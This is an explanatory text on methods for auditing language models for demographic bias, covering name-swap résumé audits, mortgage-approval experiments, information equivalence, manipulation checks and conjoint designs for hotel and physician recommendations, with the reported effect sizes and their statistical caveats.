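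On average, the names made almost no difference. The mean sentiment of the summaries varied by less than 0.01 between groups on a scale from −1 to 1, and the mean length of a sentence or summary by less than one word. But the fourth sentence sometimes changed a lot. For the same chief executive candidate, a model wrote of the "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and listed "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. Software that rates how strongly a text portrays someone as taking charge, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the first version 0.08 and the second 0.90.

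To separate such changes from noise, the researchers ran each model twice under the same name and found the size of change that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. They then counted how often swapping names produced a larger change. For the three open models, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, name swaps exceeded that size more often than repeats did. For GPT-4o-mini, the two rates were nearly the same.

The researchers also simulated a hiring decision. Two models acted as judges and scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, based on the résumé, on the fourth sentence of the summary alone, or on the whole summary. For each résumé, the flip rate was the share of the 28 possible pairs of names that landed on opposite sides of a cutoff. If six of the eight names reached the cutoff, for instance, 6 × 2 = 12 of the 28 pairs differed, or 43%. With summaries by Gemma and a cutoff of 6, the average flip rates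 were:

| Judge | Résumé | Fourth sentence only | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

The judges scored some racial groups consistently higher than others when they read the résumés. When they read only the fourth sentence, the differences between group averages became negligible, but the flip rates rose. Nghiem and colleagues call this pattern "symmetric instability", which an audit of group averages would have missed.

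It is less clear how much of the instability the names caused. The simulation's flip rates compare runs with different names, but they don't subtract how often the result would flip between two runs with the same name. Of the cases in which swapping the name changed the fourth sentence unusually strongly, 72% to 88% were also unusually changeable when the name stayed the same. So the names mostly affected cases in which the model's wording was already unstable. An employer can therefore run each résumé twice under its own name to find most of the risky cases, without knowing anyone's race, and pass them to a person.

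### Opposite effects in different occupations

Effects can also cancel in a regular pattern. On November 16, 2026, PNAS published *Automating inequality?*, a study of résumés that language models both wrote and screened. Elass (2024) had registered the plan, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, with colleagues at Bocconi University in May 2024. They would tell a model that the job seeker was a woman or a man, or leave the gender out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers assigned gender at random and used six models to generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, an average of 60 per model and occupation.

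*Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but that the gap varied by occupation. Female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male applicants in occupations where women hold less than a tenth of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of screening, women in the most male-dominated occupations passed 4.8 percentage points less often than men.

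Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, argues in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. Studies that covered different occupations would indeed get different averages. Suppose a company makes three quarters of its hires in the most male-dominated occupations and the rest in the most female-dominated ones. With the effects from the study, women would score 1.35% lower than men (0.75 × (−2.7) + 0.25 × 2.7 = −1.35). Carrasco Farré recommends auditing hiring systems occupation by occupation.

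The average effect within an occupation is a conditional average effect, meaning an average over cases that share some feature. It can still hide opposite effects among those cases. Bynum and Cho note that conditional averages typically leave some variation between individual cases unexplained. But an employer can use occupational averages to identify which occupations to examine, which a flip rate alone does not allow.

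The study also separated two ways gender can affect a score. The first is through the text, because the models wrote different résumés for women and men. Women's résumés, for example, more often stressed friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a classifier could identify the applicant's gender from the wording in 81% of cases. The second is through the stated gender itself. Scores still changed when the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé. An audit that swaps names on finished résumés measures only the second effect, so it can underestimate the total effect of gender for people who let a model write their application.

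The effect an audit measures also depends on how the request is worded. Carrasco Farré reports that asking the models to be neutral about gender made little difference, while asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

### Averaging over several models

When the researchers in the PNAS study stated the applicant's gender outright, the six models on average suggested 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. When the researchers signaled gender with a first name instead, five of the models still suggested less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 suggested more, which an average over all six would hide.

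Gao and colleagues tested models that differed even more. GPT-3.5-turbo favored white names by 2.12 points and Llama-3.1-8B favored Black names by 3.01, so their average is a gap of about 0.4 points in favor of Black names. No employer who uses either model would get that result. An average that counts each model equally describes what to expect from a model picked at random from the auditor's list, which is not how employers choose their software.

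An average weighted by each model's use would be more informative. If GPT-3.5 screened 80% of applications and Llama 20%, the average effect per application would be 0.8 × 2.12 − 0.2 × 3.01 = 1.1 points in favor of white names. This figure would matter to a regulator, or to an applicant who sends the same résumé to hundreds of employers. To calculate it, the auditor needs to know what share of applications each model handles.

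Testing more résumés does not make a pooled average a better guide to models outside the audit. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs give precise results for 14 models, but the researchers selected those models deliberately, from only eight developers. A new model's result could fall outside the range they found. Pooling is safest when the individual results agree. All 13 of the later models leaned toward Black names, so their average would show the correct direction for each of them, though the gaps ranged from 0.14 to 3.01 points.

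## Changing one attribute without changing others

When an auditor replaces the name Emily Walsh with Lakisha Washington at random, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the change of name. Besides race, the two names may suggest different things about the applicants' ages, families or neighborhoods, and the model's answer could depend on any of these. To call the result an effect of race, the auditor has to assume that the name affected the answer only through the race it signals.

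### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) generalized this assumption in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. They studied surveys in which researchers describe an imaginary situation, change one detail at random and ask people their opinion. Two versions of a description are information equivalent if they leave people with the same beliefs about the background of the situation. If Z is the version a person reads (0 or 1) and B is the person's beliefs about the background, the condition is B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0) for every person.

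Changing one attribute often changes what people assume about others, because they fill in missing details from what they know about the world. In July 2015, researchers asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the simplest version, some people read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Those who read "democracy" were also more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. All ten background beliefs measured differed between the two groups. Democracies do tend to have these features, so people's assumptions brought back the confounders that random assignment is supposed to remove.

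Language models learn from text that associates names with social class. Suppose a Black name lowers the chance of a yes by 4 percentage points compared with a white name. Suppose also that the model is 10 points less likely to say yes when it assumes an applicant comes from a poor family, and that it assumes this for 50% of résumés with the Black name and 20% of those with the white name. The 4-point estimate of the name's effect is correct, but assumed poverty accounts for (0.5 − 0.2) × 10 = 3 of those points.

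Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling people to think about the situation in general terms did not help. Stating more facts, such as the country's alliances and trade, mostly corrected beliefs about those facts and closely related ones. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether the country was a democracy. In the story, an assassin shot at the president, who either survived or died and was followed by a military dictatorship. In every version, people were less willing to attack a democracy, so a failure of information equivalence does not always overturn a result.

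The researchers also repeated an experiment on welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. With a rating of the applicant as a worker added, people's assumptions about work experience and criminal records differed less between the names. But people still made different assumptions about whether the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. The researchers could not offer a story like the assassination here, because it is hard to imagine an event that assigns someone's race by chance.

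### What a name signals

Names differ in how strongly they signal race and in what else they signal. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked 7,881 people which race or ethnicity they associated with various first names, and used New York birth records to find out who chooses those names. About 92% of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, the same share as for Jabari. But only 12.8% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8% of the Jabaris'. An auditor who compares DaQuan with a typical white name therefore changes the signal of class as well as race.

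Using names like Jabari creates a different problem, because some Black names signal race less clearly than others. People recognized Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least-educated mothers, but only 59.5% when they came from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. Suppose an employer is 5 percentage points less likely to say yes to an applicant it takes to be Black, and class has no effect. An audit would find a gap of about 4.6 points with the first set of names and 3.0 with the second. The auditor might wrongly attribute the difference between these gaps to class, when it arose only because the second set was a weaker signal of race.

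Last names can strengthen or weaken the racial signal of a first name. People recognized 75.0% of Black first names without a last name, 82.5% with a typically Black last name such as Washington, and 66.5% with a typically white one such as Walsh. Names also suggest age. Gaddis's white names include Barbara and Chloe, which were most popular in different generations. An Arabic or Spanish name may suggest that the applicant is an immigrant.

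*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. An auditor can use these ratings to look for names that differ in perceived race but are otherwise rated similarly. However, the ratings come from people, and a model may associate the names with different characteristics.

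Some evidence also suggests that the problem is smaller than it looks. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little sign that employers in their experiment inferred social class from the names. PoliSciData's *Racial Names Mostly Signal Race, Not Socioeconomic Clues* summarizes research that reached a similar conclusion. These findings are also about people, so an auditor still has to test the model.

### Labels, names and cities in mortgage applications

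An auditor can state the applicant's race outright instead of signaling it with a name. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, compared this signal with two less direct ones. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six versions of each of 1,000 real US mortgage applications, labeling the applicant Black or white and setting the credit score to 640, 715 or 790. The model had to approve or reject each application and choose an interest rate from 3% to 10%.

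In one further experiment, the researchers replaced the label with a name that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black or as white. In another, they replaced it with the city of more than 50,000 people in the applicant's state that had the highest or the lowest share of Black residents.

| Signal | Difference in approval rate, Black minus white | Difference in interest rate, Black minus white |
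|---|---|---|
| Label | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Name | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City | Not statistically significant | +0.06 points |

Labeling an applicant as Black reduced approval about as much as a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score. The gaps were larger for applicants with low scores. For a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 and a $334,000 loan, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

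The researchers also tested the label on seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all available in April 2024. Every model suggested higher interest rates for applicants labeled Black, though not every model approved fewer of them. Claude 3 Opus gave usable replies for nearly all the applicants labeled white but only 74% of those labeled Black, so its approval gap of 9.8 points leaves out many cases.

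The smaller effects of names and cities are hard to interpret, partly because these signals of race are weaker. In Georgia the two cities were Stonecrest, which is 92.3% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10.3% Black. In Montana they were Great Falls, which is 1.2% Black, and Bozeman, which is 0.6% Black, so the city gave almost no information about an applicant's race. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that names and cities can also suggest financial circumstances. Their prompts stated each applicant's income, debts and credit score, but a model could still make assumptions about savings or local house prices.

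A label can lead to the same assumptions, so it does not guarantee information equivalence either. This may not matter in lending, because US lenders cannot legally use race in a decision, whatever it predicts. Race also predicted little here, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of approved loans fell behind on payments at similar rates.

The researchers also ran applications with no label. GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants labeled white slightly better than unlabeled ones, and applicants labeled Black considerably worse. Comparing only the two labels would not show that both had an effect. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" to the prompt removed the approval gap and cut the interest gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points.

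### Pronouns, affiliations and dialect

Auditors sometimes change several signals together to make an identity clearer. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. One applicant appeared as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional, and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" one. The researchers asked five models to estimate a salary, both as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

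That gap combines the effect of the name, title and pronouns with the effect of the descriptions. To separate them, the researchers took 300 résumés and also made versions with a man's name, title and pronouns but the woman's descriptions, and the reverse. Suppose the average salary estimates are:

| | Woman's descriptions | Man's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, title and pronouns | $60,000 | $60,500 |
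| Man's name, title and pronouns | $60,400 | $61,000 |

Changing the name, title and pronouns adds $400 with the woman's descriptions and $500 with the man's, an average of $450. Changing the descriptions adds $500 with the woman's name, title and pronouns and $600 with the man's, an average of $550. The two averages sum to the full gap of $1,000.

In the real experiment, which used four of the models, the man's descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. His name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of those combinations, where they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. An auditor who attributed the whole gap to the applicant's gender would also have attributed to gender the effect of words such as "technical", which an employer might consider relevant to the job.

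Pronouns signal gender more clearly than most names and reveal less about class. A title can add unintended information, since "Mrs." also indicates that a woman is married. Affiliations, such as membership in a society for Black engineers, strongly signal race but also describe something the applicant has done. Keita and colleagues wrote one set of affiliations for each racial group, so they could not separate the effect of race from the effect of those particular activities. The college an applicant attended can also signal race, but changing it changes the applicant's education too.

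Dialect is even harder to change in isolation, because it affects the grammar and wording of every sentence. Keita and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues found that models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, and that fairness instructions hid the bias only superficially. The models in that study are more than two years old. A dialect audit needs pairs of texts that mean the same thing, and even then the model may be responding to how formal the writing seems.

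### Country names and national income

A country's name can carry as much background information as a person's. AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026), in *Need or Reputation?*, had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person came from one of 32 countries in the Global North, the other from one of 80 in the Global South. The researchers tested all 2,560 pairs of countries in both orders. (In a pilot with one request at a time, the models had approved everything, which revealed no preferences.)

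The three large models usually chose the person from the Global South, and the two small ones usually chose the person from the Global North. To find out whether the large models were responding to the region or to poverty, the researchers looked up each country's GDP per person. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × log₁₀(GDP of the South country / GDP of the North country) + c × order

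P is the chance that the model chooses the person from the Global South. If the two countries have equal incomes, the logarithm of their income ratio is zero, so a gives the model's preference in that case, averaged over the two orders.

| Model | Chose the Global South | Estimate at equal income |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
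| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n E2B | 30.2% and 14.9% | 11–13% |

The large models' preference for the Global South was weak, absent or reversed when incomes were equal. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that this preference mostly reflects economic need. The small models' preference for the Global North hardly changed with income.

The audit varied the country names, but it could not vary the countries' incomes. Poor countries also differ from rich ones in the strength of their universities and in political stability, so the income result is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. The result also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because the Global South country was the richer one in only 6.3% of comparisons. Monaco and Liechtenstein were among the seven least-chosen Global North countries for all five models, and AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the models may have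 responded to a country's size or its apparent capacity for research. An auditor could test the effect of need more directly by keeping the country fixed and randomly varying whether the prompt says the person's university can pay for the article.

The name "Georgia" was ambiguous because it can refer to the country or the US state. Claude mentioned this in 39% of its explanations involving Georgia. Gemma cited closeness to the professor's university in 40% of the cases where it chose Georgia, compared with 9% for other Global South countries, so it was probably often choosing an American.

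### Manipulation checks

A manipulation check tests whether a treatment conveyed what the auditor intended. An auditor can run this check on a language model by asking it to identify the attribute. Four models identified Keita and colleagues' Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants as intended in at least 98.5% of answers about full résumés. They identified the Native American applicants as intended in 48% of answers and the white applicants in 8%. In most of the remaining answers, the models answered that they could not tell.

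Such a check can fail even though the signal works, because a model that will not guess an applicant's race when asked might still treat the applicant differently because of race. The check can also succeed when the model's decision does not depend on race, since answering a question about race and recommending someone for a job are separate tasks.

Even a perfect result does not establish information equivalence, because a model that identifies every Lakisha as Black may also identify every Lakisha as poor. To find out, the auditor needs to ask about things that should be the same in both versions, which Dafoe and colleagues call a placebo test. The auditor could ask the model to guess each applicant's age, birthplace and parents' education, and compare the guesses between names. The most useful questions are about facts that the name might suggest and that could affect the decision.

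If the model's guesses about an applicant differ when only the name changes, the name carries other information, but the recommendation may not have depended on it. Even if the guesses match, the model could still infer different things that the auditor didn't ask about. The auditor should ask for these guesses in separate requests from the recommendation, because a question about an applicant's parents could influence a recommendation made afterwards.

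### Facts the prompt leaves out

Researchers who use language models to imitate people have run into the same problem. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products. They meant to vary only the price, which they set at one of 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price. But when they asked the model to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to report that the customer had paid more last time and that a competing product also cost more.

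The simulated purchases were also unrealistic. In a survey of about 1,000 people, fewer were willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers first became more likely to buy as the price rose from zero, then less likely.

Stating the missing facts does not reliably fix this. Adding personal details such as the customer's age and income helped somewhat. But when the researchers stated the price of a competitor to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, a comparison real shoppers often ignore. The model no longer had to guess the competitor's price, but it gave that price far too much weight. In another test, adding more facts about each customer made the predictions more accurate at first, then less accurate.

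Gui and Toubia argue that better models will not solve the problem, because the prompt is ambiguous. "The product costs $5" could mean that a researcher set the price at $5, or that the customer happened to find it at $5. In the second case, the price is a clue about the store and its other prices. If the two meanings call for different answers, no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt. Gui and Toubia therefore told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range. This made the predictions more accurate for every model they tested, by 1% to more than 60%.

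A simulated customer is wrong if real customers would behave differently, but an audit measures what the model itself does. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a hotel less often when its price falls, because it infers poor quality from the low price. The deployed assistant would do the same, so the audit should count that response as part of the effect. Missing facts, such as the hotel's quality, become a problem only when the auditor explains the effect, for example by claiming that the model penalizes low prices in themselves.

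The other details in a résumé limit where an audit's result applies. A three-line résumé leaves more for the model to assume from the name than a two-page one does, so the name may have a larger effect. An auditor should therefore give the model about as much detail as it would get in real use. Adding the education of each applicant's parents would reduce the model's guessing about class, but employers don't receive résumés like that, and the model might give the new fact too much weight.

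For the same reason, telling the model that the names were assigned at random would not suit the main audit, since no employer's prompt contains such a notice. An auditor could still add the notice in a second run. If the gap then disappeared, this would suggest that the model had been using the names as information, although the gap might also have disappeared because the notice revealed that the prompt was a test.

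### Rewriting the text twice

An auditor who wants to test the effect of a cover letter's tone has to change the whole letter rather than a single word, and can use a language model to rewrite it. But a model told to make the letter more confident may also fix its spelling, and comparing the rewrite with the original would then measure the combined effect of both changes.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) developed a way to remove such errors when studying reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. Their method rewrites each text to change the attribute, rewrites the result to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original.

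Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that has the attribute if w = 1 and lacks it if w = 0. The estimated effect for one text is:

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)), if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)), if the original lacks it

The average over all the texts estimates the average effect of the attribute.

The researchers tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.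 Over the whole set of reviews, the double rewrite gave estimates near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single rewrite gave more biased estimates as they added more typos.

The errors cancel if the unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the model rewrites the text, and if their effect on the score adds to other effects without interacting with them. Correcting typos in every rewrite meets the first condition. But suppose that rewriting a cover letter to sound confident also adds a claim about experience, which raises the score by 3 points, and that rewriting it to sound modest removes the claim. The effect of correcting typos cancels, but the 3 points remain in the estimate for tone. A dialect audit could fail similarly if rewriting into standard English tidied the text more than rewriting into African American English did.

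The other assumption is doubtful for yes-or-no recommendations, because a typo can change the answer only for applicants near the cutoff. If the unintended changes are still the same in both directions, the comparison gives the effect of tone in letters written in the rewriting model's style, which could differ from its effect in the applicants' own letters. An auditor also has to read a sample of the rewrites, since Reber and colleagues admit that judging the quality of rewrites is subjective.

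### Can race be a cause?

Some scholars doubt that any experiment can measure an effect of race. The dispute starts from a common definition of discrimination, under which an employer discriminates when it would have acted differently if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Phenomenal World (2019) traces this definition through the computer scientist Judea Pearl to a US court decision. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), the definition allows researchers to conclude from an audit that they have found racial discrimination.

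The definition applies only if someone's race can change while everything else stays the same. Critics say no such change exists. They argue that race is partly made up of where people live, how others treat them and what their families have experienced, so a person of a different race would differ in those ways too. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes the objection that Pearl's question treats race as if it were only skin color. If the critics are right, the phrase "the effect of race with everything else the same" does not refer to anything.

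Greiner and Rubin replied in 2011 that the experiment only has to change the race that the decision maker perceives. This fits an audit with invented résumés, because no real person has to change. But perceived race may lead to other assumptions, as in the experiment with Emily and Latoya. The auditor must then decide whether an assumption about poverty is part of perceiving someone as Black or a separate belief to hold constant.

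In 2016, Sen and Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of components, such as names, dialects and neighborhoods, some of which an experimenter can change. Under this approach, an audit measures the effect of one component. This makes the audit's claim more precise, but it doesn't settle which components belong to race, and researchers cannot assume that the other components have the same effect as a name.

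In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the definition itself, arguing that "discrimination", like "cruelty", both describes an act and judges it. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of what the racial categories mean in a society and a theory of fairness, and a difference in callback rates can provide neither. A defender of audits can accept much of this and still consider the difference useful evidence. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) point out that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, a legal category. If the two are equivalent, these experiments could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

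Suppose a model ignores names but recommends members of a society for Black engineers 5 percentage points less often than members of a general engineering society. An auditor who follows Greiner and Rubin would ask whether the membership lowered the rate by changing the race the model perceived. Sen and Wasow could treat the membership as a component of race, and the 5 points as the effect of that component. Kohler-Hausmann would ask what such a society means in a country where engineers have long excluded Black people, and whether it is fair to mark someone down for joining. All of them could accept that the 5 points are the effect of listing one society rather than the other on the résumé.

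## Randomizing many attributes at once

A model's choice of hotel can depend on price, guest rating, number of reviews and other attributes. An auditor who changes only the price learns the effect of price for just one kind of hotel. Randomizing several attributes at once shows how much each one matters across many hotels, and whether the effect of one depends on another.

### Full factorial designs

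A full factorial design uses every combination of the values being studied. For example, two ratings, two prices and an eco-label that is present or absent make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 hotels. Four have the higher rating and four the lower, and both groups contain the same mix of prices and labels. The difference between the groups is therefore the average effect of the rating alone.

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used this design to study how a model matches freelancers with projects. The researchers work for Malt, a European freelance marketplace, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Malt uses. They invented profiles of French web developers and varied ten attributes, including skills, years of experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, and a first name that suggested a European woman, a European man or an Arab man. They report 10,800 profiles,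 although the attribute values they list would give 21,600 combinations. Pairing each profile with 16 project descriptions gave 172,800 cases. The model scored the chance of a hire three times for each case, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Having too little experience lowered the score the most, by 2.25 points. Having no record on the platform lowered it by 1.2 points, and having the wrong skills by 0.7. Asking for either more or less than the client's €400 a day also lowered the score. The names made almost no difference on average (+0.002 points for women and +0.001 for Arab men). In a second experiment, with web content writers instead of developers, women scored significantly lower than men.

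A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the developers' scores. So the model scored these profiles largely as if adding up points for each attribute, and the average effects describe its behavior well.

A full factorial quickly becomes unwieldy because every new attribute with three values triples the number of profiles. The hotels in the audit by Baig and colleagues had three possible ratings, three prices, three review counts and four features with two values each, which makes 3³ × 2⁴ = 432 different hotels. The models saw five hotels at a time, and there are about 14.7 trillion ordered lists of five different hotels, before counting the different travelers and wordings.

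### Sampling the combinations

In their conjoint design, Baig and colleagues sampled the combinations instead. They showed each model 3,024 sets of five hotels, or 15,120 hotels in all. Each of the 432 possible hotels appeared about 35 times, which is too few to measure its chance of being recommended precisely, but each of the three ratings appeared about 5,040 times. As *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) explains, researchers therefore estimate the average effect of each attribute rather than the effects of whole combinations.

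The political scientists Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced this average, the AMCE, in 2014. With the notation of *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) slightly simplified, it is:

AMCE(ℓ, ℓ₀) = Σ π(b) × [Ȳ(ℓ, b) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, b)]

Here ℓ is the level of interest, such as a rating of 4.7, and ℓ₀ is the comparison level, such as 3.9. The letter b stands for one combination of the other attributes, and π(b) is the probability of drawing it. Ȳ(ℓ, b) is the average chance that the chooser picks a profile with level ℓ and the other attributes b. In a survey, this average is over respondents and competing profiles. In an audit of one model, repeated requests take the place of respondents.

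The auditor chooses the probabilities π(b), so the AMCE depends partly on the design. Suppose an eco-label raises a hotel's chance of being recommended by 20 percentage points if the hotel costs the same as its competitors, but has no effect if it costs more. If the auditor draws the higher price half the time, the AMCE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 points. If the auditor draws it nine times in ten, the AMCE for the same model is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 points.

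Auditors usually draw every value equally often, but in real markets some values are more common than others. An auditor who wants a result for hotels in Chicago can draw prices and ratings as often as they occur there, or reweight the results afterwards. In the example, reporting the 20 points and the zero separately would be even more useful.

Researchers usually estimate AMCEs with a linear probability regression. Each hotel shown to the model is one row of data, coded 1 if the model picked it and 0 if not, and the regression estimates how much each attribute level adds to the chance of being picked. Because the attributes are independent, each coefficient is close to the difference between the shares of hotels picked at two levels of an attribute. With five hotels in a set, the average hotel has a 20% chance of being picked. The effects Baig and colleagues report imply a chance of about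 6% for hotels rated 3.9, 16% for those rated 4.3 and 38% for those rated 4.7. These percentages are called marginal means, and the differences between them are AMCEs.

The rows are not independent, because picking one hotel rules out the other four. Researchers therefore cluster the standard errors by choice set, treating each set of five hotels, rather than each hotel, as a separate piece of evidence. If several models answer the same sets, clustering also accounts for features of a set that affect their answers.

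### Hotels and physicians

Two audits from 2026 used nearly the same design. Baig and colleagues tested twelve models: GPT-4o-mini, three Gemini models, four Claude models and four open models. The requests came from a business traveler, a family on a budget or a couple who cared about sustainability. Every hotel had four stars and was near the city center.

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models choose among five invented family physicians. They randomized each physician's rating, reviews, fee and other attributes, and used names to signal gender and ethnicity. The patients were new in town, chronically ill or uninsured. The audit produced 40,068 scored responses, about 21,000 of them from the main experiment and the rest from reruns under changed conditions.

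The table gives the average effects in percentage points:

| Change | Hotels | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | +8.1 |
| Rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | +31.4 |
| Middle price instead of lowest ($189 vs. $129; $140 vs. $90) | −21.4 | −14.5 |
| Highest price instead of lowest ($249 vs. $129; $190 vs. $90) | −30.0 | −20.0 |
| Most reviews instead of fewest (2,100 vs. 45; 400 vs. 12) | +8.3 | +8.4 |
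| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Responds to reviews or feedback | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Belongs to a hotel chain or hospital system | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | |
| Telehealth visits | | +2.8 |
| 28 years in practice instead of 8 | | +2.1 |
| Female name instead of male | | +2.5 |
| Last in the list instead of first | −3.7 | −6.2 |

Rating and price mattered most in both audits. For hotels, responding to reviews had an effect so small that it passed an equivalence test for being negligible, although hotels often invest in such responses to win over human guests. (Two of the three hotel researchers work for Fandaqah, a company in the hospitality business.)

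Rewriting the hotel descriptions as web search results changed no effect by more than 1.3 points. The effects differed much more between models. Eco-certification added 0.2 points for one model and 29.9 for another. The order of the list had almost no effect on most of the models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points.

The physician audit also found effects of ethnicity. Compared with white-sounding names, South Asian names raised the chance of a recommendation by 2.9 points, Hispanic names by 2.8 and Black names by 1.3, while East Asian names made no detectable difference. Women with Hispanic names had the highest chance, 5.7 points above men with white-sounding names.

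These name effects are harder to interpret than the effects of rating and fee. Gillani and Baig used four first names and four surnames for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and found that it mattered which of them a physician had. Part of the apparent effect of ethnicity may therefore come from particular names. The hotel names were meant to be neutral, but a similar check found that they mattered too. This is less of a problem because the names were random and nobody was trying to measure their effect.

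The physician panel also provides little evidence about the assistants most patients use, because six of its seven models were small open ones that can run on a personal computer and the seventh was GPT-4o-mini. Even within this panel, the preference for women ranged from clear to nearly zero. The researchers excluded a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 7B, because it used up its allotted output on reasoning before answering.

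In a separate pilot, four Claude models each answered 50 of the choice sets and picked physicians with East Asian names 31% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for white names. The larger panel showed no such pattern. The agreement among the four models is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because they all answered the same 50 sets. If the physicians with East Asian names happened to have better ratings or lower fees in those sets, all four models would have favored them for that reason.

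### Converting effects into prices

Percentage points are hard to judge, so both audits converted their effects into dollars. Raising a physician's fee by $100 lowered the chance of a recommendation by 20 points, or 0.2 points per dollar. A female name raised the chance by 2.5 points, as much as a fee cut of 2.5 / 0.2 = $12.50. In the hotel audit, raising the price by $120 a night lowered the chance by 30 points, or 0.25 points per dollar. Being listed first raised a hotel's chance by 2.9 points over the average of the other four positions, which is worth 2.9 / 0.25, or about $12 a night. For physicians, the first position was worth about $11 a visit.

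This calculation assumes that every dollar counts equally, but in the audits the first dollars added to a price had more effect than later ones. The first $60 added to a hotel's price subtracted 21.4 points, and the next $60 subtracted only 8.7. The first position is therefore worth about $8 at the low end of the price range and $20 at the high end. For physicians, the first $50 subtracted 14.5 points and the next $50 subtracted 5.6, so a female name is worth roughly $9 at the low end and $23 at the high end. The largest dollar values also exceed the price differences tested. Gillani and Baig value a rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 at $157 a visit, but no two fees in their audit differed by more than $100.

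A price equivalent also depends on both the attribute's effect on the recommendation and the model's sensitivity to price. A female name was worth $31 when the patient was new in town and $2 when the patient was uninsured. The models reacted far more strongly to fees when the patient was uninsured, which lowers the dollar value of every other attribute.

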